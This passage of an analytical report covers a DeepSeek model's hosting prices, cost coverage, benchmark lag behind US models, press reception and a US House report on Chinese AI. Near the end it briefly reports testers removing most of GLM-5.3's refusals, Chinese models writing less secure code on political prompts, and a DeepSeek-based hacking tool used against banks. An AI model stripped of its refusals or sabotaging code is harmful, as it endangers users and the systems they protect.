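| DeepInfra, standard service | $0.098 | $0.003 | $0.294 | $0.031 |
| Cloudflare | $0.10 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.046 |
| InferenceNet | $0.08 | $0.008 | $0.50 | $0.049 |
| Relace | $0.05 | $0.008 | $0.60 | $0.051 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.051 |
| Fireworks | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.102 |

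Relace had the lowest price for new input, but it charged more than twice DeepSeek's off-peak rate for cached input, so running an agent there would cost no less than using DeepSeek off-peak. InferenceNet limited the context to 262,000 tokens, about a quarter of what the model can handle. DeepInfra's standard service had neither drawback and cost less than a third of DeepSeek's peak price for the example task.

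These prices can change quickly. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts output prices for V4 Flash models* (2026) recorded five changes between 9 and 17 November to the October model's price on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts. Output prices ranged from $0.108 to $0.60. The site attributes the changes to DeepSeek, but they more likely reflect different hosts offering the lowest price at different times. Buyers can save money by using the cheapest host, but the changing prices make it hard to plan a budget.

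Running the model oneself is rarely the cheapest option. If, for example, the eight-processor server it needs costs $24 an hour to rent, or $3 per processor, the same money would buy 235 example tasks at DeepSeek's peak prices. To match that price, the server would have to complete 235 tasks every hour, generating about 3,300 tokens per second continuously. Matching the off-peak price would take twice as many tasks per hour. The server also costs the same when idle, and someone has to maintain it.

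Large hosts can spread these costs over many customers. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* invited enquiries from companies planning a deployment with "2,000 GPUs + a storage cluster". An organisation might still prefer to run its own server to keep confidential data in-house or to avoid depending on a Chinese company, but that would usually cost more than using a large host.

### Did DeepSeek's prices cover its costs?

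The available evidence suggests that DeepSeek covered the cost of running its models even at its low summer prices. Prices below cost would probably have to rise. In August, Wallstreetcn's *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105* reported that DeepSeek's paid service for developers brought in $400–500 million a year with a gross margin above 50%. If the report is right, the direct costs of the service, which for a language model are mainly computing costs, took up less than half of its revenue.

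The figures came from unnamed people and describe the business before the V4.1 models existed. DeepSeek has since raised its price for output, and it says the new architecture lets it serve more users at a lower cost. Other hosts' prices are independent evidence of what the model costs to run. DeepInfra charged less than DeepSeek did, and it has no obvious reason to subsidise DeepSeek's model for long. Some hosts may have accepted losses at launch to attract customers, so first-day prices are only a rough guide to costs.

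DeepSeek raised its prices in August because it was short of capacity, according to APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to the models. The rise doesn't show that DeepSeek had been selling at a loss, either. DeepSeek limited each account to 2,500 simultaneous requests for V4-Flash and 500 for V4-Pro, and described the new prices as a way to allocate resources more reasonably. Charging more during the Chinese working day fits this explanation, since it gives customers a reason to move work to quieter hours.

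None of this shows whether DeepSeek's revenue also covered research, training and salaries, which gross margin normally leaves out. The same question applies to American companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that enormous usage will let the company pay for training without high margins. The SemiAnalysis test doesn't prove that Anthropic loses money on subscriptions, because it valued the allowance at list prices. Those prices may be well above Anthropic's costs, and many subscribers use only part of their allowance.

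DeepSeek reserves the right to change its prices, and it gave only three days' notice of the August rise. Users of the October model could respond to a rise by moving to another host with the same weights, which users of a closed model cannot do. Google, for example, has announced that the price of its closed model Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027.

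## How many months behind the best US models was it?

The October model was roughly four to seven months behind the best US models when DeepSeek released it. Most published estimates cover older DeepSeek models or other companies' open-weight models, so this range comes from applying their method to the October model's scores.

### From a gap in scores to a gap in time

A gap in points is hard to interpret because a point is worth more on some tests than on others. To convert it into time, take the DeepSeek model's score and find the first publicly available US model that scored at least as high on the same test:

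lag = release date of the DeepSeek model − release date of the first US model to reach its score

The lag is measured from the first US model to reach the October model's level. Independent testers found the October model about level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released 100 days earlier, on 9 July, but other US models had reached that level before then. Claude Fable 5, whose release Epoch AI dates to 9 June, scored 50 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. The October model scored 45 on a minor revision of that version, so its lag was at least 130 days, or 4.3 months.

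The lag could be longer, because an older US model such as GPT-5.5, from April, may also have reached 45. Kimi K3 helps to set an upper limit. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind US models when its weights came out in July, so the first US model at its level probably appeared in April. The October model scored one point higher than Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index. If it really was at least as good, it was at most about six months behind.

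That upper limit is rough because a one-point difference could be due to chance and because Raschka used a different index. Artificial Analysis designed that index, the Progress Index, to compare models released years apart.

### How the answer changes with the benchmark

The same calculation gives very different results on other tests. All the lags below are minimums because these comparisons leave out many older US models.

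| Test | October model | Earliest listed US model to match it | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, developers' own scores | 77% | Muse Wonder Full, 79.0% | 12 October | At least 5 days |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSeek's table | 42.3% | Claude Opus 5, 51.8% | 24 July | At least 85 days |
| Surge AI's finance test | 12.5% | Claude Opus 5, 23.8% | 24 July | At least 85 days |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 42.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 44.5% | 9 July | At least 100 days |
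| Intelligence Index 4.3 | 45 | Claude Fable 5, 50 | 9 June | At least 130 days |

The Intelligence Index is a better basis for a general estimate than DeepSWE because it combines ten tests and an outside company runs all of them. On DeepSWE alone, DeepSeek could seem to have practically caught up.

The model was probably closer to the frontier in programming than in science. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it on FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 programming tasks. A model passes a task only if the project's maintainer would accept its change. DeepSeek's model scored 28%, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%. Google's new Gemini 4 Argon scored slightly lower than DeepSeek's model, at 25.7% (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, DeepSeek's model scored only 13%, compared with 20% for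 Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

### DeepSeek's earlier models on Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on a single scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives a model's expected score at any level of ability. This makes it possible to compare models even if one was tested mostly on easy benchmarks and another mostly on hard ones.

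Epoch AI compiled its list of scores and dates before the October release, but the list includes two earlier DeepSeek models. The lags below are calculated from that list.

| Model | Release | ECI | First US model to reach that score | Its release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro preview | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31 July 2026 | 154.4 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 11 December 2025 | 7.6 months |
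| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |

DeepSeek's lag seems to have shrunk by about a month between April and July, but the scores aren't precise enough to confirm it. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 152.2 to 156.1 for the July model's score. The lag would be 8.4 months at the bottom of that range and 5.8 months at the top.

The October model has no score on this index, so its lag can only be estimated by guessing what it would score. If it would score the same as Kimi K3, it was 7.4 months behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which passed that level in March. If it would match GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 161.1, it was 5.8 months behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Both guesses suggest a somewhat longer lag than the Intelligence Index does.

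### Estimates for DeepSeek's April model

In April, DeepSeek advertised V4-Pro's performance as "rivaling the world's top closed-source models", but it also estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by about 3 to 6 months.

Outside estimates for V4-Pro range more widely. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the gap from the earliest proprietary model with the same Intelligence Index score. For V4-Pro, that was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was only 2.2 months older.

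CAISI, the US government's testing centre, estimated that the model was about 8 months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine used private material that developers could not have trained on.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4-Pro and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

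| Estimate for V4-Pro | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek | Its own assessment | 3 to 6 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks | About 8 |
| Calculation from Epoch AI's scores | ECI | 8.5 |

The longest estimate is four times the shortest, although both concern the same model line and nobody disputes the release dates. They differ because testers matched V4-Pro with different US models. CAISI found it close to GPT-5, which came out six months before Sonnet 4.6. CAISI's estimate agrees with the ECI calculation, which is some reason to prefer the longer estimates, and DeepSeek's own range looks a little optimistic.

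None of these figures applies directly to the October model, which was considerably stronger.

### Estimates for open-weight models as a group

Other estimates track whichever open-weight model was best at the time, and that was often not DeepSeek's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several:

- In May 2026, the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from about three months in an October 2025 estimate.
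- In September, they trailed by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.
- In October, they trailed by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based this estimate on GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

The four-month average corresponded to a gap of 8 ECI points. The best US score had risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Epoch AI presumably compared dates instead, so the estimate can evidently differ by months depending on the method.

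Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models were 4.4 months behind closed models. The estimate uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. Mozilla found that the length closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If an open model could manage seven-hour tasks, the best closed model could manage tasks of about 12 hours.

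The most recent estimate is Raschka's. He counts the days from when a proprietary model with an equal or higher score first became available to when the open model's weights became public. By this count, DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, was 130 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.

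On 3 December, 29 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, Raschka put its lag at 93 days. Both this figure and the earlier one are correct. The earlier one is the lag at release, and the 93-day figure adds the time since then. Counted the second way, the October model's lag on the Intelligence Index grew from at least 130 days at release to at least 177 by 3 December.

In *Prediction*, Dborin used a chart of the gap on the Intelligence Index to predict that a frontier open model would appear on 3 December 2026. Raschka's figures for that day show that the gap had not closed.

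### What distorts the estimates

Estimates of the lag are unreliable when the best models score so close to a benchmark's maximum that the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point, called saturation, within one to three years. DeepSeek's September model led both US models in DeepSeek's table on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so a calculation based on that row would show no lag, even though the model was far behind Claude Opus 5 on version 4.0. Saturation usually makes the gap in points look small, but it can also exaggerate the lag in months, since a model one point below the maximum may be matched with a US model from many months earlier.

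Public tests also appear to understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Leaked questions or training aimed at well-known tests could explain the difference, or the private tests may happen to cover skills that open models lack. Whatever the reason, an estimate of the lag based mainly on public tests is probably too low for unfamiliar work.

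The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Both can be true because R1 was a much stronger model than V3. But since one release can change the estimate so quickly, a trend based on a few such points deserves little confidence.

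Comparing public release dates misses part of the gap because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. DeepSeek has private models as well, so the real lag depends on how long each side waits before release. If a US company tests a model internally for three months and DeepSeek does so for one, a public lag of five months means a real lag of seven. The public lag is still the right measure for someone choosing a model, because nobody outside these companies can use the unreleased ones.

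Most of the comparisons above also set a "Flash" model against expensive flagships. A larger V4.1 model would probably have lagged less. But the Flash model was the best DeepSeek had. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis as calling the September model DeepSeek's "new flagship". Comparing it with US flagships is therefore a fair measure of what each company had on sale, but a weaker measure of how well DeepSeek could do with a model of the same size.

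The October model also trailed when compared with small US models. It scored 32 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 even at low effort. But it beat GPT-6 Luna on FrontierCode, 28% to 25.2%, so the result again depends on the task.

### The standing in early December 2026

The October model lost ground quickly after its release. Artificial Analysis published version 5 scores for it and its rivals ten days later, on 27 October:

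| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
| **October model** | DeepSeek | **32** |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 |

The October model and GLM-5.3 then shared first place among models whose weights anyone could download. Moonshot took that place a week later when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 14 points ahead of DeepSeek's model. Kimi K3.1 Pro also had the highest Terminal-Bench 4.0 score of any model in the comparison, at 67%, so on that one test an open-weight model did not lag behind the US models.

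Amazon then released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December. Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached first. The October model had scored 5 points below Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, so it was probably weaker than Ergo. That would make it third at best among open-weight models, though still among the leaders in programming.

US companies had also improved their models. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison on 3 December with a Progress Index score of 368, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, 33 points above DeepSeek's October model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each led DeepSeek's model by roughly 200 points in Arena's November programming ranking.

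DeepSeek had not responded with a larger model by 13 November, when it added application services such as web search and speech recognition. Its release list up to then includes no V4.1-Pro or V5. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the top open-weight model on 3 December, so no later DeepSeek release had displaced it by then.

The only public trace of V5 in late October was in DeepSeek's code. TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) reported that the names "deepseek-v5", "deepseek-v5-open" and "deepseek-v5-next" appeared in tests for the DeepSeek Harness. The tests check which models the program offers and when it prompts for an upgrade. They contain no specifications, scores or release date. The names may be placeholders, since programmers often use made-up names in such tests.

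## What did experts and the press make of the comparison?

In October, most commentators praised the model for what it could do at its price. A few enthusiasts said it matched leading US models, but they relied on DeepSeek's own benchmark table and demonstrations. Bloggers who tried it themselves found it cheap, slow and uneven. US companies had already been adopting Chinese open-weight models for months, and in November two congressional committee chairs called the practice a security risk.

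### Level with the best, or good value?

Some of the most favourable verdicts came from Chinese technology bloggers within a day of the release. In *崩了5个小时后，DeepSeek发布最新模型，实测完，真的杀穿了*, 猿大侠 (2026) wrote that the October model beat GPT-5.6 Sol in almost every ability and Claude Opus 5 in some. The blogger took this claim from DeepSeek's table, so it is not independent evidence. In *实测DeepSeek最新模型*, 四木相对论 (2026) mentioned a developer who saw a resemblance to Claude Opus 5.5 in DeepSeek's hand-picked demonstrations.

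Even DeepSeek's table supports a more modest verdict. 四木相对论 counted 11 benchmarks in it, and the October model came first on four.

The Information wrote only that the improvements brought the model "closer to frontier models". This assessment agrees with the outside tests more closely than the others do.

The Chinese business press concentrated on price. Caixin's *DeepSeek发布新模型 称成为新的最优性价比模型* (2026) translates roughly as "DeepSeek releases new model, says it is the new best value for money". Its reporter, Yang Zirui, wrote that DeepSeek had announced the model was on the Pareto frontier for performance and cost.

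That is a weaker claim than "best value", because many models can be on the frontier at once. The cheapest model on a chart always qualifies, however badly it scores, because no other model costs less. Yang noted that Zhipu, Alibaba, StepFun and Xiaomi had all used the same language about their own recent models.

Some Chinese developers compared the model mainly with its predecessor. On release day, LINUX DO forum user Eeevan (2026) posted *Deepseek 1017 猫榜编程测试出分了，提升可观*, sharing results from an outside programming test and joking that OpenAI might have given such a large improvement a new version number. Eeevan was still waiting for the "real" DeepSeek model, a V4.1-Pro.

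### Headlines and the evidence behind them

The claim that DeepSeek rivals ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini dates from April. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) attributes it to DeepSeek, which was describing the V4 preview's results on major benchmarks. Three of the council's senior fellows assessed the preview, and none of them thought that it had caught up:

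- Chris McGuire, who works on China and emerging technologies, judged it "not competitive with frontier U.S. models". He pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper put it level with American models about six months old.
- Jessica Brandt, who works on technology and national security, called it an incremental advance over other Chinese models and put the US lead at about seven months.
- Michael Horowitz, who works on technology and innovation, agreed that US models were ahead but thought it mattered more which country's models people adopted.

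The claim and these verdicts concern the older model. Caixin did not repeat the claim in October, and TechNode presented the release simply as an update. Still, DeepSeek's model names are so similar that a reader could easily apply an old headline to the new model.

September's headlines carry the same risk. Franzen's article for VentureBeat had a headline about benchmarks "eclipsing" GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but DeepSeek's September model beat both on only four of the 14 tests that had scores for all three. The article's own summary was more accurate, saying that early outside evidence pointed to good performance for the price "rather than a clean intelligence lead".

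Ishtiaque (2026), in *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China’s AI Push With 16 New Models*, described Chinese developers as challenging US tech giants. The article came out on 13 October, four days before DeepSeek released its October model. Its main evidence was the number of models that leading Chinese companies had released in September, which doesn't show how good those models were.

The boldest claim about the October model is that it beats GPT-6 Astra. That claim rests on DeepSeek's chart for a single coding benchmark, DeepSWE, and Astra is clearly ahead in outside tests.

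### What reviewers found when they tried it

四木相对论 asked DeepSeek's October model, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to recreate DeepSeek's most widely shared demonstration, a 3D model of the Forbidden City. Each model ran in its own company's harness at the default effort level. DeepSeek's model took 37 minutes, longer than the other two.

The blogger liked the DeepSeek model's palace design, captions and colours. But the model built a single palace instead of a whole complex, the main gate vanished when viewed from behind, and a row of hollow buildings stood on the city wall. The American models made mistakes too, and the blogger concluded that all of them were mediocre, each with its own bugs.

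The test is therefore better evidence about DeepSeek's demonstration than about its rivals. DeepSeek also used its own harness and, according to its launch notice, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, needed few prompts and very few rounds of interaction. The blogger's result was visibly worse, perhaps because DeepSeek used a higher effort level or published the best of several attempts.

猿大侠 compared the October model with GPT-6 Sol on three creative tasks. The first two required writing code to make a video, and the last required using the 3D program Blender.

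| Task | October model | GPT-6 Sol | Reviewer's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video explaining a flying Tesla | 48 minutes, 2.9 yuan | 7 minutes, 7.8 yuan | GPT-6 Sol's was easier to follow |
| Video introducing the October model | 28 minutes, 1.9 yuan | 3 minutes, 5.6 yuan | DeepSeek's was better |
| 3D recreation of the flying Tesla | 60 minutes, 1.97 yuan | 27 minutes, 21 yuan | GPT-6 Sol's was better |

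DeepSeek's model cost a fifth as much in total but took nearly four times as long. Only the cost supports the headline's claim that it had crushed the competition. One attempt at each of three tasks is also weak evidence of how either model usually performs.

Even the cost advantage depended on when the tasks were run. The blogger presumably paid off-peak prices, because DeepSeek released the model on a Saturday afternoon and the review appeared on Sunday. At weekday peak prices, the three tasks would have cost about 13.5 yuan with DeepSeek's model, or roughly 40% of what they cost with GPT-6 Sol instead of 20%.

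The October model generates text quickly, so its long running times probably came from writing more or taking more steps, though heavy traffic after the launch may have contributed. For the first video, DeepSeek's model saved less than a dollar and took 41 minutes longer. That trade is worthwhile for a company that runs jobs overnight, but not for someone waiting at a screen.

In *我向新版 DeepSeek 许了个愿，4 块钱让特斯拉飞起来*, Zhang (2026) of the Chinese technology site ifanr was more enthusiastic. Zhang also used the model to make a flying Tesla for 4 yuan, and joked that the model was good enough to "take off".

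Reliability was another practical concern. Two days before the release, Caixin reported that DeepSeek's service had malfunctioned for nearly five hours and had failed often since September. Customers who run the model themselves or use another host avoid these failures.

### Why US companies use Chinese models

Horowitz argued in April that cheap, open models can spread widely without being the best. In June, *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek* (Hale, 2026) reported on US technology companies that had found American AI too expensive. The most detailed evidence comes from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Two US House committees investigated the three companies between April and November.

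Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one model handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls. At that volume, saving one cent per request would be worth about $1.2 million a year.

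Airbnb also values control. It customised the models and ran them on servers in the United States, which a company can do with a closed model only if the developer allows it. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

Anysphere built its product Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It said Composer 2 performed comparably to top OpenAI and Anthropic models at a fraction of the cost. The public learned of the Chinese origin only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

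DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs on each of 25 families of Chinese models it had deployed. It estimated that replacing one, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

These cases show why companies choose Chinese open-weight models, but they are weak evidence of demand for the October model. The models Airbnb and Anysphere are known to have used came from Alibaba and Moonshot and were adopted well before October.

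### The House report

Two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar of Michigan (House Select Committee on China) and Andrew Garbarino of New York (House Homeland Security Committee), released their findings on 20 November in a report called "Beijing's AI Playbook". They also examined whether US companies had a good American alternative, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

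In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs do not dispute the companies' reasons and acknowledge that Chinese models are inexpensive, customisable and competitive. They argue that Huawei's and ZTE's telecoms equipment spread through American networks in the same way, before Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They expect AI models to be harder to remove, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Composer 2 shows how hard a model's origin can be to trace. DoorDash's experience only partly supports the chairs' expectation, since it could have replaced most of its Chinese models quickly.

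They also warned that companies could come to depend on Chinese developers who later change their terms. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The warning applies less to the October model, whose MIT licence has no such condition. A company could keep using its copy whatever DeepSeek or Beijing did next, though it might not get later versions.

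The committees accepted that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the separate risk of sending data to China. That risk remains a concern for anyone who uses DeepSeek's own service.

Running a model locally does not fix flaws in the model itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees cited researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Companies that use these models for programming have good reason to take this flaw seriously, because an ordinary benchmark would not reveal it, but they could test the October model for it before using the model.

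The committees were also worried about hacking. Their main example was the newest model from Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3. An American AI developer reported in September that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairs concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But their example implies a lag of about five months, which is only slightly shorter, and Epoch AI's October estimate was longer.

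Open weights make such abilities harder to control. Testers spent about $4,400 to cut the rate at which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The concern probably extends to DeepSeek, whose September model scored about the same as GLM-5.3 at turning software flaws into attacks. In late September and early October, before the October model came out, an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

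However, these dangers come from publishing powerful models and have little to do with whether Airbnb or DoorDash uses one. Attackers could still download the October model even if every American company stopped using it. The American open-weight models that the committees want would carry the same risk, because people could strip their safeguards too.

The report's 12 recommendations include listing the AI models inside each product and banning Chinese models from federal contract work and high-risk functions of critical infrastructure. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supported the committees' warning. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), he said that companies would "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's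 request for comment.

Chinese industry experts had already criticised the investigation in August, after the committees wrote to DoorDash. They called it politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But the proposed ban would let most private companies keep using Chinese models, so the extra cost would fall mainly on federal contractors and infrastructure operators.

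The committees argued in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) that American companies should not have to choose between expensive or restricted US models and Chinese ones. Their November report noted that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese models. Eleven days later, Amazon released Ergo, which is probably stronger than DeepSeek's October model. If Ergo is also cheap enough to run, companies like Airbnb will have the American alternative that the committees found missing.
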